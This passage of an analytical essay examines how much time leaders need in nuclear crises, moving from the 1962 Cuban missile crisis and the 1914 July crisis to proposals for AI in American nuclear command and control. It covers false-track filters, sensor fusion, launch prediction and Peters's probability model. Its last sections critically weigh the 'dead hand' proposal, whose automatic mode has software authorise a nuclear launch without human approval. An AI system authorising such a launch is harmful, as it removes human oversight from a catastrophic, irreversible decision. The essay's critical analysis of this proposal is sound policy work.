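Kennedy heard both cases on Saturday 20 October, in a meeting that lasted more than two and a half hours. According to the minutes of the National Security Council (1962), sixteen missiles were already operational, and their crews could fire them about eighteen hours after a decision to do so. General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued that this was the last chance to destroy the missiles because the Soviets would soon camouflage them. Kennedy agreed that the threat was growing every day and noted that about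 fifty missiles might be ready by mid-December.

McNamara argued against the air strike on practical grounds. He said it would destroy two-thirds of the missiles at best, and that the Soviets could fire some of the rest from mobile launchers. The Joint Chiefs' plan involved 800 attack flights and would kill several thousand Russians. He thought an invasion would probably follow, and that the Soviet response could lead to general war.

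Some advisers tried to combine the two plans. John McCone, the director of the CIA, wanted a blockade followed by an air strike if the Soviets did not dismantle the missiles within 72 hours. McNamara thought such an ultimatum was too risky. Kennedy chose to begin with a blockade while the military prepared an air strike in case the blockade failed. He expected to learn within a day or two whether work on the missile sites had stopped.

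In a December 1962 interview (The American Presidency Project, *Television and Radio Interview*), Kennedy said that he and his advisers would probably have made a less prudent choice if they had needed to act within a day. He said that about fifteen people had frequently changed their views over five or six days because every option had serious disadvantages. He also valued the blockade because it left other steps open if it failed.

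Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, similarly judged in *Thirteen Days* (1969) that the advisers would have chosen something much riskier if they had been forced to decide in 24 hours. Both men had reason to praise a process that had ended well, but the recordings support their main point, since they show that the president favoured an air strike on the first day. The memoir is less reliable about Robert Kennedy's own part. It presents him as an early opponent of a surprise attack, but the minutes for 20 October show that he supported Taylor's "last chance" argument and called a combination of blockade and air strike very attractive.

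A week of discussion did not correct some of the group's most important mistakes. McNamara told the meeting that 6,000 to 8,000 Soviet personnel were in Cuba, and McCone admitted that nobody knew whether nuclear warheads had arrived. Soviet sources later showed that more than 40,000 troops and the warheads were already there, including about a hundred warheads for short-range weapons that could have been used against an invasion. The advisers did, however, find a first step that was less likely to be disastrous if their information was wrong.

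A long discussion also doesn't always produce a good plan. Officials spent months preparing the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, and Kennedy said in the interview that their advice had been unanimous and wrong. In 1962 the advisers disagreed openly and had to defend detailed alternatives. The comparison suggests that time helps mainly if people use it to look for reasons against a plan.

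Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* argues that an AI trained on the official thinking of 1962 might have recommended destroying the Soviet missiles in Cuba before they became operational. It therefore proposes that the ban on AI launch decisions should also cover conventional strikes on nuclear weapons. This makes sense because a conventional attack on Cuba could have started a nuclear war. But nobody can test what such an AI would have recommended, and Brookings accepts that a very good one might have advised restraint. Most of those at Kennedy's meeting on 16 October also favoured an air strike at first, so the AI's advice would have been no worse than theirs, and the danger would have come from acting on it that day.

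### From the blockade to a private bargain

Kennedy announced the blockade on television on Monday 22 October, calling it a "quarantine" because a blockade is traditionally an act of war. Several members of Congress heard the evidence only that day and preferred a different course. Kennedy later said that they would probably have agreed with him if they had spent five days examining the alternatives.

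The Soviet leaders used the time too. Notes of their meetings, made public decades later, show that on 22 October they discussed whether to let their commander in Cuba use short-range nuclear weapons against an invasion. They withheld permission while they waited for Kennedy's speech. Ships carrying weapons stopped or turned back before reaching the blockade line. By 25 October Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was ready to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba.

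Khrushchev made that offer in a private letter on Friday 26 October. On Saturday he also publicly demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Many of Kennedy's advisers opposed the trade because it might look like abandoning an ally under pressure.

But the idea had already come up a week earlier, when McNamara told the National Security Council that the United States would have to offer something in return and be prepared to withdraw its missiles from Turkey and Italy. Kennedy agreed that the United States would have to acknowledge this at an appropriate time. Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, wanted to offer immediately to give up the missiles in Turkey and the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay. Kennedy sharply rejected giving up the base and was willing to discuss the missiles only later.

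On Saturday evening Robert Kennedy met Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador. Kennedy offered a public promise not to invade Cuba and an assurance that the American missiles would leave Turkey within a few months, provided the Soviet government kept the assurance secret. On Sunday Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba. He had decided to accept the American terms before the details of the secret assurance reached his colleagues, so historians disagree about how much it mattered.

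This exchange could not have taken place if American aircraft had attacked on the first or second day. Khrushchev needed time to see that Kennedy would enforce the blockade but also negotiate. Kennedy needed to find out which concessions would be enough, and he could not have learned that for certain through analysis in Washington.

### The submarine B-59

On the same Saturday, American destroyers found a Soviet submarine, B-59, in the Atlantic near the blockade and dropped small explosive charges to signal it to surface. The destroyers' crews did not know that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. The United States had sent Moscow an explanation of the signals, but Soviet submarine officers later said they never received it.

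Vadim Orlov, a communications intelligence officer on board, described what followed in a recollection published in 2002. The air was hot and foul, and the submarine had lost contact with Moscow. According to Orlov, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have begun and ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. After consulting Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, and Ivan Maslennikov, the boat's political officer, Savitsky calmed down and decided to surface.

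In a 1997 talk, Arkhipov placed the greatest danger after the submarine surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it and fired close to the bridge. He said a commander could instinctively have ordered a dive and then used his weapons, without working out whether the aircraft were firing at the submarine or only near it.

Other Soviet submarine officers have doubted that Savitsky ever gave the order Orlov describes. Orlov describes a consultation, although popular versions often say that three officers voted and Arkhipov alone refused. There is good evidence that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo and that its officers could have mistaken signals for an attack. The evidence is much weaker on how close they came to firing and exactly what Arkhipov said.

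If Orlov is right, a few minutes of conversation mattered a great deal. This somewhat supports requiring more than one person to agree before anyone uses a nuclear weapon. His account is weaker evidence for the value of long deliberation, because by then the officers had spent days in conditions that probably made their judgment worse.

### Fast messages and slow decisions

Communication was poor between the two governments as well as with the submarines. Khrushchev's private letter of 26 October took almost twelve hours to travel from the American embassy in Moscow to the State Department, because staff had to translate, encode and transmit it in parts. The public message with the extra demand arrived before Washington had answered the letter. When Khrushchev accepted Kennedy's terms on 28 October, Radio Moscow broadcast his reply so that it would reach Washington sooner.

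Because messages were slow, each leader had to make choices based on what the other had wanted many hours earlier. The delay gave neither of them more time to think about the current situation. In June 1963 the two governments therefore agreed to set up a direct link between Washington and Moscow, the hotline, which began working that August.

The hotline used teleprinters, machines that sent typed text, though it is popularly pictured as a red telephone. Officials preferred text because leaders speaking through interpreters could easily misunderstand each other. A written message would arrive quickly, but the recipients could still translate it carefully and discuss it before replying.

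Delays in communication are therefore dangerous, even though taking longer to decide may help prevent nuclear war. In his December interview, Kennedy complained that papers stayed on desks too long and that his government had taken many weeks to answer a note Khrushchev gave him in Vienna. He wanted officials to work faster, even though he was glad to have had several days to decide about Cuba. An AI program that translated an enemy's message in seconds would leave more time for discussion, provided nobody demanded an equally fast answer.

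### July 1914

Kennedy had recently read *The Guns of August*, Barbara Tuchman's history of the start of the First World War. According to his brother's memoir, he did not want anyone to write a similar book about October 1962. The political scientist Ole Holsti later systematically compared the crises of 1914 and 1962 in *Crisis, Escalation, War* (1972).

Holsti and his colleagues at Stanford University collected diplomatic documents written by the leaders of Austria-Hungary, Germany, Russia, France and Britain in 1914. They coded the statements for features such as mentions of time pressure and whether leaders described a government's choices as open or closed. As war approached, leaders mentioned time pressure more often. They increasingly saw their own actions as necessary, while believing that their enemies still had alternatives. This is dangerous because each government waits for another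 to give way. By contrast, Holsti found that leaders in 1962 worried about acting too quickly and tried to leave each other room to retreat.

The July crisis of 1914, however, lasted more than five weeks, from the assassination of the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne on 28 June to Britain's entry into the war on 4 August. The Cuban crisis lasted thirteen days, from Kennedy's first briefing to Khrushchev's announcement. The total length of a crisis is therefore not enough to prevent war.

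Austria-Hungary used much of that time to prepare privately for war. István Tisza, the Hungarian prime minister, had time to object to an attack on Serbia, and did so on 7 July. But the delay also gave his colleagues time to win him over, and a week later he had dropped his opposition. On 23 July Austria-Hungary sent Serbia its ultimatum, with only 48 hours to reply.

Serbia accepted most of the demands. Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany read its answer on the morning of 28 July and concluded that there was no longer any reason for war. He suggested that Austria-Hungary occupy Belgrade, the Serbian capital, and then negotiate. Austria-Hungary declared war the same day, before his proposal could have any effect.

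Military plans then reduced the remaining time. Russia needed weeks to call up its reserves and move its armies to the frontier, so its generals wanted to start mobilising early. Germany planned to defeat France before the Russian army was ready, so Russian mobilisation put Germany under pressure to attack. Tsar Nicholas II approved general mobilisation on 29 July, cancelled it that evening after a telegram from the Kaiser, and approved it again the next day when his ministers and generals insisted. The fairly quick and direct channel between the two emperors delayed Russian mobilisation by about a day, but it couldn't remove the reasons for haste.

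Holsti's comparison draws on documents that may not show what leaders believed, because leaders often justify themselves by writing that they have no choice. The two crises also differed in many other ways. Five major powers were involved in 1914, none of them had nuclear weapons, and some leaders were more willing to fight a major war than Kennedy and Khrushchev were. The comparison makes it plausible that time pressure contributed to war in 1914, but it can't separate that effect from the effects of these other differences.

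### The dangers of a long crisis

Time in a crisis may help leaders to think, but it also gives accidents more chances to happen. Several serious ones occurred in late October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, when American bombers and missiles were on their highest alert of the Cold War. On 26 October the Air Force test-launched a long-range missile as scheduled from a California base where it had put nuclear warheads on other missiles because of the crisis. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that such incidents were a normal result of running complicated organisations at high alert.

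On 27 October, the worst day of the crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down a U-2 without Moscow's permission and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Another U-2, sent to collect air samples near the North Pole, strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters tried to intercept it, and American fighters carrying nuclear-armed air-to-air missiles took off from Alaska to protect it. The next day, Khrushchev told Kennedy that the Soviet Union could have mistaken the stray U-2 for a nuclear bomber.

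Waiting also let military preparations continue. Soviet crews kept working on the missile sites during the blockade, and by 27 October American intelligence judged that all the medium-range missiles were ready or nearly ready. Taylor had warned that a later attack would bring heavier losses, and he was probably right. In 1914, too, each day of inconclusive diplomacy brought the armies closer to being able to attack.

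The usual reply is that slow decisions also stop accidents from becoming wars. Kennedy's advisers had agreed on 23 October that if a reconnaissance plane was shot down, the United States would attack the site responsible. When the Soviets shot down Anderson's plane four days later, Kennedy decided to wait. An automated system that followed the agreed policy would have attacked. Kennedy had time to notice that the policy no longer suited the situation now that a settlement seemed possible.

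During the first six days, while the advisers moved from an air strike to a blockade, Soviet leaders did not know that Kennedy had found the missiles, and American nuclear forces were not yet on high alert. The most dangerous incidents came after his speech, when both sides had forces on alert and were watching each other. The advisers' change of mind therefore added little risk of an accident, although it let the Soviets continue building. The bargain took several more days, which were much more dangerous.

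In a hypothetical case, a decision made today has a 20 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war, and six days of discussion would cut this to 10 per cent. If each day of waiting also has a 1 per cent chance of producing an accident that starts a nuclear war, the total risk of waiting is 1 − (0.99⁶ × 0.9), or about 15 per cent, so waiting is safer. If the daily accident risk is 3 per cent, the total rises to about 25 per cent and waiting is more dangerous. Nobody knows the real numbers for 1962, but a delay that reduces the risk of war in a quiet week could increase it when forces are on high alert.

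A president today might not get six days to deliberate in private, as Kennedy did. Kennedy's secrecy did not last much longer than that, and on 20 October Bundy told the meeting that pressure from journalists was becoming intense. Private companies now sell detailed satellite images, so outsiders might discover missile sites before the government had decided what to do. Leaders might then have to deliberate mostly in public, with their forces already on alert. According to an article in War on the Rocks that applies Schelling's ideas to the digital age, disinformation, faster events and less time for decisions would leave more of a crisis to chance.

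## The argument for using AI to give leaders more time

If leaders decide better with more time to think, AI that speeds up the work before a decision could help them. Sarah Mineiro made this case in the CSIS debate of January 2025. She had worked at the Pentagon, for the House Armed Services Committee and at Anduril, which builds military AI. According to Breaking Defense, she argued that every minute spent working out what is happening leaves one less for judgment. She wanted computers to recognise patterns, classify objects and calculate flight paths, leaving people to do what they do best. Neither she nor Scharre suggested letting AI decide whether to launch.

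Some military operations centres have obvious room for improvement. Breaking Defense describes staff officers who still type in information by hand or relay it by secure telephone.

In Blair's timeline, about three minutes pass between the first satellite detection and the early-warning teams' report, and up to five more while officers alert the president and connect advisers. Faster analysis could shorten the first three minutes. It would save less time on the telephone calls, and it could not bring a missile within radar range any sooner. If it saved two minutes, the president would have nine minutes to deliberate instead of seven.

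### What Strategic Command wants from AI

General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said in October 2024 that his command was developing AI tools to help leaders respond to complex and urgent situations. He added that AI must never make the decisions. A month later, in remarks quoted in TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), he said that if a president told him what to accomplish, he would have to ask for a couple of hours to work out how. He said he would much rather return with options in a couple of minutes.

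Cotton wanted to offer the president more choices in the time available, whereas Mineiro wanted to extend that time. After a missile warning, a president who dislikes the prepared war plans has almost no time to get a new one. A fast planning tool might produce a plan for a smaller or better-suited strike. But the president would then have more to read, and nobody would have spent months checking the new plan for mistakes.

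In a written statement to the Senate in March 2025, which Hays reproduces, Cotton said that AI would "enable and accelerate human decision-making" and promised a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" seems to extend the promise to some of the analysis that comes before the decision. Lin finds such commitments unclear on this point because governments have not said whether "the loop" includes the assessment of early-warning data.

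Admiral Richard Correll took over the command in December 2025, according to The Washington Times (2026). In August 2026 he told its annual symposium that the Pentagon was integrating AI while modernising NC3 and replacing its nuclear forces (Salem, *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*). Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander* summarises another speech from that month, in which he warned that adversaries could use AI to speed up their targeting, which would leave less time for decisions and raise the risk of escalation.

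Some uses of AI would save time after the president has decided. Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command wants AI to find the fastest and safest route for a message from the president to the forces, because some channels may be compromised. In Blair's timeline, a minute saved in sending the order would let the president decide a minute later and still meet the deadline. The AI would not need to judge whether an attack was real or what the enemy wanted.

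### Sorting out false missile tracks

The Space Force, which operates the American warning satellites, follows more than 6,500 possible missile events a month, or about nine an hour. Sodders (2023) writes in *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* that there are some 1,200 false events for every real one. These are false tracks, series of sensor readings that look like a moving missile but come from something else, not warnings of nuclear attack. Operators have to check them and throw them out.

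Existing programs join successive satellite readings into tracks, some of which are false. In 2024, the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software to help tell these from missiles. It examines dozens of features of each track, such as speed and altitude, and compares them with what engineers know about missiles and false tracks. John Stengel of Northrop Grumman told C4ISRNET that the company was training the software on real data. He also said that false tracks become more common as satellites' sensors become more sensitive.

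In a trial on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, the method removed 80 per cent of the false ones without discarding any real event. At that rate the operators' workload would fall from about nine tracks an hour to about two. Reim reported in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that the software was due to enter operational use in 2025.

The trial is good evidence that the program can recognise false tracks, but it may be weaker evidence that the program rarely misses real launches. If real launches were as rare in the trial as they are in daily work, it included only about 83 of them. By the formula that gave 3/n for crises, a program that detected all 83 could still have a miss rate of up to about 3.5 per cent. The testers may have included many more real launches.

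If the program's errors were independent, a miss rate of this size would hardly matter in an attack by hundreds of missiles, because the program would still report nearly all of them. But the errors might not be independent, since a program that misread one missile of a new type could misread every missile of that type. Stengel said engineers would add new foreign weapons to the training scenarios as they appeared, though engineers could add only the weapons they knew about.

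The time saved and the risk also depend on whether the software labels the tracks it rejects or hides them. Stengel described a system that would tell the operator a track did not look like a real missile and let the operator decide. Sodders describes the aim as showing operators fewer false events. Hiding tracks saves more time, because operators who only get labels still have to look at every track. But operators can catch a mistaken label, while they would have no chance to notice a missile that the software had wrongly hidden. Radar might still detect that missile several minutes later.

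### Combining the sensors

The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys technology from commercial companies, has a more ambitious project. Its *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* invited companies to submit proposals by 24 September 2026 for software that would combine satellite images, radar, live video and classified intelligence reports.

Such a system would first match records from different sources that seem to concern the same object. It would then classify the object, try to identify who launched it, and issue an alert with a confidence score. Suppose a satellite detects heat at a known test site, radar picks up a single object leaving it, and an intelligence report from the previous week mentions a planned test. An analyst might need several minutes to find all three. The Defense Innovation Unit wants results on screen within five seconds of the data arriving,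 and preferably within two.

Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) connects the request mainly with missile defence, where operators must quickly decide how to use a limited supply of interceptors. The request does not mention nuclear command, but the same missiles could matter to nuclear warning teams. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) discusses the project, alongside Northrop Grumman's software, as a possible model for NC3.

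Using one program to combine heat and radar evidence could weaken the safeguard of requiring both. If the program merges them into a single score, a fault in it could make both kinds of evidence look convincing. But the Defense Innovation Unit asks for transparent reasoning and a record of where the data came from, so an officer could see that a score of 95 per cent was based on one satellite and wait for the radar.

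Some errors would get past even a perfect combination of sensors. In November 1979, a training tape was loaded into a live American warning computer. Lin thinks an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have reported a real attack. A realistic training tape contains everything the sensors would show if missiles were coming, so someone had to look beyond the data to find the mistake.

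The proposed alerts could go to an analyst in the loop, a person on the loop or an automated process. For nuclear warning, Cotton's promise about "informing" decisions seems to rule out at least the fully automated process.

### Predicting a launch before it happens

A prediction that an enemy was preparing to fire could give leaders hours instead of minutes to decide. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes growing military interest in such predictions, as part of what is called "left of launch". The term refers to the period before a missile takes off, and covers cyberattacks, sabotage and strikes on launchers as well as intelligence gathering.

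Rhombus Power, a company with a $200 million Air Force contract, sells software that reportedly made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 (78 per cent) were right. That leaves about 19 wrong predictions a day. The percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the questions were, and it does not show how well the software would predict a nuclear launch. The company, which has a commercial interest in the claim, also says it helped calm a confrontation between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases was not preparation for nuclear use. If so, this is the kind of benefit Mineiro had in mind.

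Early prediction also gives leaders a reason to strike first, and it can frighten the other side. Shanahan considers it especially destabilising if AI can reliably find mobile launchers and submarines, because a state that expects to lose these weapons may feel pressure to use them early. In the earlier calculation, this raises S, the loss from being struck first, relative to F, so that state would attack at a lower level of suspicion. One country might therefore gain time to decide by leaving its opponent with less.

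### Peters's percentages

Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation would go further than the sensor projects. In August 2026 he proposed that the Pentagon build a model of how China's leaders make decisions. The model would include profiles of individual leaders, their assumed goals, the forces on each side and how much each side thinks is at stake. During a war, planners would describe a possible American strike, and the model would estimate how likely each Chinese response was.

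Peters illustrates this with invented numbers. If the United States destroyed a naval base on the Chinese island of Hainan with conventional weapons, the model might give these results:

| Chinese response | Probability |
|---|---|
| Large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan | 68% |
| Nothing | 20% |
| A nuclear strike on the American base in Guam | 10% |
| A nuclear strike on Hawaii | 2% |

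He also imagines a president who has ordered a nuclear response to a Chinese nuclear attack. The commander would ask the model which version of the strike was most likely to end the war and which was most likely to bring a full-scale nuclear reply. People would still choose, and the model would be a "single input".

To be useful, these numbers should be calibrated. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 10 per cent chance happen about one time in ten, those given a 2 per cent chance happen about one time in fifty, and so on. Without calibration, a commander can't tell whether "2 per cent" means a small risk or a large one. Weather forecasters can check their calibration because they make a forecast every day and soon learn what happened. Calibration is not enough by itself, since someone who gave the long-run average chance of rain every day would be calibrated but no help in deciding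 when to carry an umbrella.

Suppose someone wanted to check whether strikes like the one on Hainan led to nuclear retaliation 2 per cent of the time or 10 per cent. Out of 90 comparable strikes, an average of about two would lead to nuclear retaliation at the lower rate, and about nine at the higher rate. A reasonable rule would be to accept the higher rate if five or more strikes led to nuclear retaliation, and the lower rate otherwise. This rule would give the wrong answer less than one time in twenty, whichever rate was true. With far fewer than 90 cases, no such rule would be that reliable. After only twenty strikes, for instance, there would be a 12 per cent chance of seeing no nuclear retaliation even if the true rate were 10 per cent.

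The United States has never attacked a naval base in nuclear-armed China, so there are no comparable cases. India and Pakistan have fought each other with conventional weapons since both acquired nuclear ones, but their forces, aims and geography are very different from those of the United States and China, and neither used a nuclear weapon. No one could collect comparable cases over time either, because the first nuclear response to such an attack would change how every government behaved, and later strikes would not be comparable with earlier ones.

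A model could still produce precise percentages by simulating the Hainan strike thousands of times, but the percentages would reflect its designers' assumptions about China's leaders.

Peters replies that people face the same problem. He describes nuclear strategy as anticipating an adversary's response in extreme and largely unprecedented situations, so commanders have to guess with or without a model. He thinks it would be irresponsible not to use AI if it can predict these responses better than people.

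The lack of cases counts against people as well as AI, but it also means that nobody can show the model is better. The closest available test would be to have it predict lesser events, such as whether China responds to an American arms sale with military exercises. If the model did worse than experienced analysts on hundreds of such questions, there would be little reason to trust it about Hainan. Doing better would count in its favour, but a war is so different from an arms sale that the result might not carry over.

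Numbers are less ambiguous than words. An adviser who speaks of "a small chance" of nuclear retaliation might mean 2 per cent or 10, and the president might not ask which. Two advisers who have to write down a number will find out whether they disagree. But a commander who hears several opinions in words and a single figure of 2 per cent from a model might give the figure too much weight. The model could reduce this problem by reporting how its estimate changes under different assumptions. A range from 1 to 30 per cent would be less satisfying, but it would show the commander how uncertain the estimate is.

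### Exploring a crisis in advance

Models may be more useful before a crisis, when planners are looking for possibilities and do not need an exact probability. Leo Keay, writing for RUSI, says the goal of his own research on American nuclear strategy is exploration rather than prediction.

Keay gives an LLM military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from war games, and has it compare the downsides of escalation and restraint at each decision. He repeats the exercise hundreds of times under different conditions. One scenario is a war between the United States and China over Taiwan in 2030. In these simulations, a side tended to use nuclear weapons first when it was about to lose the conventional war in the region, well before its survival was in doubt. The nuclear strikes were usually limited, and the wars more often ended in stalemate or bargaining than in a clear victory.

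He reports that exercises with human players led him to similar conclusions. The two sets of results are not fully independent, because the material he gave the model included lessons from war games. Planners could still use the results to decide what to examine more closely. For example, if the simulations often turn nuclear after a particular kind of defeat, planners can ask whether real leaders would react that way and whether the United States could offer them a way out.

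Critics worry that this kind of work could make very unlikely events seem normal. Keay expects AI to examine millions of scenarios where people now examine a handful. If only 1 per cent of a million simulated crises ended in nuclear war, planners would have 10,000 detailed stories of how war began. They might read a few dozen of the most striking ones, prepare for them, and gradually come to expect them. An enemy that noticed the preparations could take them as a sign of hostile intent. LLMs' training text may add to the problem, since historians write more about wars than about crises that did not lead to war.

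Planners have also ignored disasters because they seemed improbable, and a large set of scenarios could help them avoid that mistake. They can limit the risk of overestimating the odds of such disasters by reading a random sample of the scenarios along with the dramatic ones, and by studying the simulated crises that ended peacefully. Planners usually have time for these checks, but a commander in a war may not.

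### Which uses are acceptable

Lin proposes six conditions that make using AI in nuclear systems less risky. Mistakes should have minor consequences, and civilian companies should already be doing something similar. People should have time to review the output, and there should be a clear right answer to compare it with. The rest of the system should be able to work without the AI, and someone should be able to limit the damage if it fails. Lin thinks a use makes more sense the more of these conditions it meets, but does not combine them into a score because they measure different things.

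He does not rate the uses described here. A rough application of his conditions might look like this:

| Condition | Filtering false tracks | Combining sensors | Peters's model in a war | Exploring scenarios in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes cost little | No | No | No | Usually |
| Similar civilian uses | Some | Yes | Few | Some |
| Time for review | Very little | Very little | Minutes to days | Weeks or months |
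| Clear right answer | Usually | For an object's path, but not its purpose | No | No |
| Work can continue without the AI | Yes, if the old process stays | Depends on the design | Yes | Yes |
| Someone can limit the damage | Yes, with radar and human checks | Yes, if the original data stays visible | Only before the strike | Yes |

The false-track filter does well because its errors are easy to define and other sensors can reveal them. Exploring scenarios does well because people have time to challenge answers that may be wrong. Peters's model has neither advantage if commanders use it in a fast-moving war.

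Shanahan is more concerned with the combined effect of many AI systems. He sees clear value and little risk in using AI for warhead design, weapon safety and scientific research. For anything that might influence a launch decision, he wants the military to study all the AI involved as a whole, including tools in ordinary intelligence and conventional weapons. If the combined effect is bad enough, he would accept limits or outright bans.

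If ten systems each gave the right answer 99 per cent of the time, and their errors were independent, at least one would be wrong about one time in ten. Each system might pass a test like Lin's on its own, but the combined information given to the president would contain an error that often.

Shanahan also wants analysts to disclose any generative AI, such as an LLM, that contributed to an assessment behind a nuclear option, so that leaders know what part AI played in the advice they receive. He considers current LLMs too unreliable and too hard to understand for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions, so he would probably object to a version of Peters's model built on one. Peters quotes Shanahan's warnings about AI in nuclear command and agrees that people must decide, but would allow AI to be used much closer to the decision.

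### Where the saved minutes would go

Mineiro assumes that leaders would use the extra time to think. This is plausible after a missile warning, because the missiles' flight time sets the deadline and a president gains little by responding early. But the benefit depends on the procedure. The first briefing in Blair's timeline may already come before the radar evidence. If faster analysis moved that briefing from minute nine to minute seven, the president would benefit most from the extra two minutes by waiting for the radar evidence.

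A longer crisis has no fixed deadline, and military officers often value speed for its own sake. Neuman called speed probably the most critical thing AI could offer. Correll described AI as a way for his staff to complete their decision cycles faster than America's adversaries, in an interview with DefenseScoop that Formosa Deportiva's *Comandos de combate generando planes de guerra más rápido y antes* carries in Spanish. Speed makes sense in a conventional battle, where the side that moves first may win. But if both sides save an hour on analysis and act an hour sooner, neither gains time to think, and each has less time to learn what the other's last move meant.

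Shanahan judges that the dangers of greatly speeding up nuclear decisions probably outweigh the benefits, and Peters repeats this judgment. Neither objects to faster analysis itself. A government that wanted leaders to spend the saved time deliberating could write that into its procedures, for example by forbidding officers to recommend a launch before radar has confirmed the attack, however quickly the software reports. Such a rule would do no harm in a crisis that lasted for days, but after a warning of missiles from a nearby submarine, it could use up all the time the software had saved.

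## Two answers to short warning times, automatic retaliation and delayed retaliation

Faster analysis might give a president two more minutes after a missile warning, but an enemy's new weapons could take those minutes away. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argue that American leaders may soon have too little time to decide, and that the United States should consider a system that would retaliate automatically. Winnefeld also thinks the time is dangerously short, but he proposes letting the president delay the response by several hours.

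### Which weapons shorten the warning

Soviet bombers needed hours to reach the United States in the 1950s, and missiles reduced this to half an hour or less. Lowther and McGiffin fear that hypersonic weapons and cruise missiles that radar can hardly detect will shorten it further. They quote Rich Moore, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, who says a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch.

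A missile flying at five times the speed of sound covers roughly 550 kilometres in six minutes. An enemy would need a ship, aircraft or submarine within that distance of Washington to give it so little warning. Ordinary ballistic missiles fired from a submarine just offshore already pose much the same problem.

A hypersonic glider, such as Russia's Avangard, launches on a long-range rocket, then separates and glides through the upper atmosphere, turning as it goes. In *Whither Skynet?*, a reply to Lowther and McGiffin, O'Brien (2019) says the Avangard is slower than a normal long-range missile over a long path, so it would give leaders more time. AI Frontiers also says gliders are not much faster, but that they get much closer before anyone detects them. It estimates they could cut the time leaders have to decide from 15–30 minutes to less than ten.

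The two claims may be compatible, because they seem to measure warning time from different moments. Satellites should detect the rocket's hot exhaust whether it carries a ballistic warhead or a glider. Radar, however, cannot detect objects below the horizon. A ballistic warhead 1,000 kilometres up comes into a radar's view about 3,400 kilometres away, roughly ten minutes before it passes overhead. A glider 50 kilometres up comes into view only about 800 kilometres away, or two minutes before it passes. Gliders would therefore not change the timing of the first satellite alert, but they would delay the radar confirmation that American procedure requires.

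The slowest weapons may give the least warning. An ordinary cruise missile takes more than half an hour to fly 550 kilometres, but its launch produces little heat and it can fly low along a winding route, so leaders might learn of it only when it exploded. O'Brien acknowledges this danger but says it has existed for decades, and that the Soviet Union could have sent dozens of submarines to fire such missiles at Washington. He is also unimpressed by Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, which could destroy a port but could not get near the headquarters of Strategic Command in Nebraska.

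Lowther and McGiffin are right that an attack on Washington might leave the president only a few minutes, or none, but they are less convincing when they present this as new. A few cruise missiles could not destroy hundreds of silos or reach the submarines on patrol. A short warning time therefore endangers the president much more than it endangers the nuclear force as a whole.

### Choosing the response in advance

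Lowther and McGiffin discuss four ways to deal with short warning times. The United States could build forces that can survive a surprise attack and then retaliate, for example by putting its land-based missiles on trucks and trains. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. It could station missiles so close to Russia and China that their leaders had equally little time to respond, and hope that this led to arms control. Or it could let AI detect an attack, select a response that the president had already approved, and order it.

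They see serious drawbacks in every option. Absorbing an attack might kill the president and many other Americans and destroy much of the arsenal, and they call striking first "antithetical to American values". They also admit that AI often fails, and that a program cannot be trained on repeated nuclear wars as it can on repeated games of Go. They say they mainly want the United States to face the problem, whichever solution it picks.

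About five years later, their second article for War on the Rocks, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, described the AI option in more detail. After an election, the new president would study many possible attacks with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each. The system would store these choices and could run in two modes. In manual mode, it would process warning data quickly and show the president the stored response that best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to a stored response and authorise the launch without human approval. A president could switch to automatic mode during a crisis and tell the enemy so.

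This proposal moves deliberation to a calmer time. Presidents do not take part in the military's regular nuclear exercises, according to Lowther and McGiffin, so they would face these decisions for the first time in a real attack. Under the new procedure they could spend weeks on the choices beforehand, hear objections and change their minds. The proposal also avoids part of the training-data problem, because the software would only have to recognise the attack, not learn from past nuclear wars what a wise response looks like.

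A president who decides in advance whether to retaliate cannot know how the crisis will begin, what the enemy will offer during it, or whether the attack will be a mistake. Kennedy faced this problem in 1962, when he set aside the agreed policy of attacking any site that shot down a reconnaissance plane.

The number of possible attacks is another difficulty. Suppose planners describe an attack by six features, such as the attacker, the number of missiles and the likely targets, and each feature can take four values. That gives 4⁶, or 4,096, combinations. At ten minutes each, a president would need about 17 working weeks to decide on all of them. In practice the president would decide on perhaps a few dozen, and the software would use the decision for the nearest match. Somebody would have to define "nearest". A five-missile attack on a remote base may be numerically close to one on a city,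 though a president might want to answer them very differently.

To guard against errors, Lowther and McGiffin propose that several algorithms of different design assess the same data, and that a person must step in if the algorithms disagree. This should reduce false alarms, although programs written separately tend to share some mistakes. But it also makes the system less reliable in a real attack, the case that is supposed to justify it. If each of three algorithms recognised a real attack 95 per cent of the time, and their errors were independent, all three would recognise it only 86 per cent of the time (0.95³). In about one real attack in seven, the system would wait for a person, who might already be dead.

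### How Perimeter was meant to work

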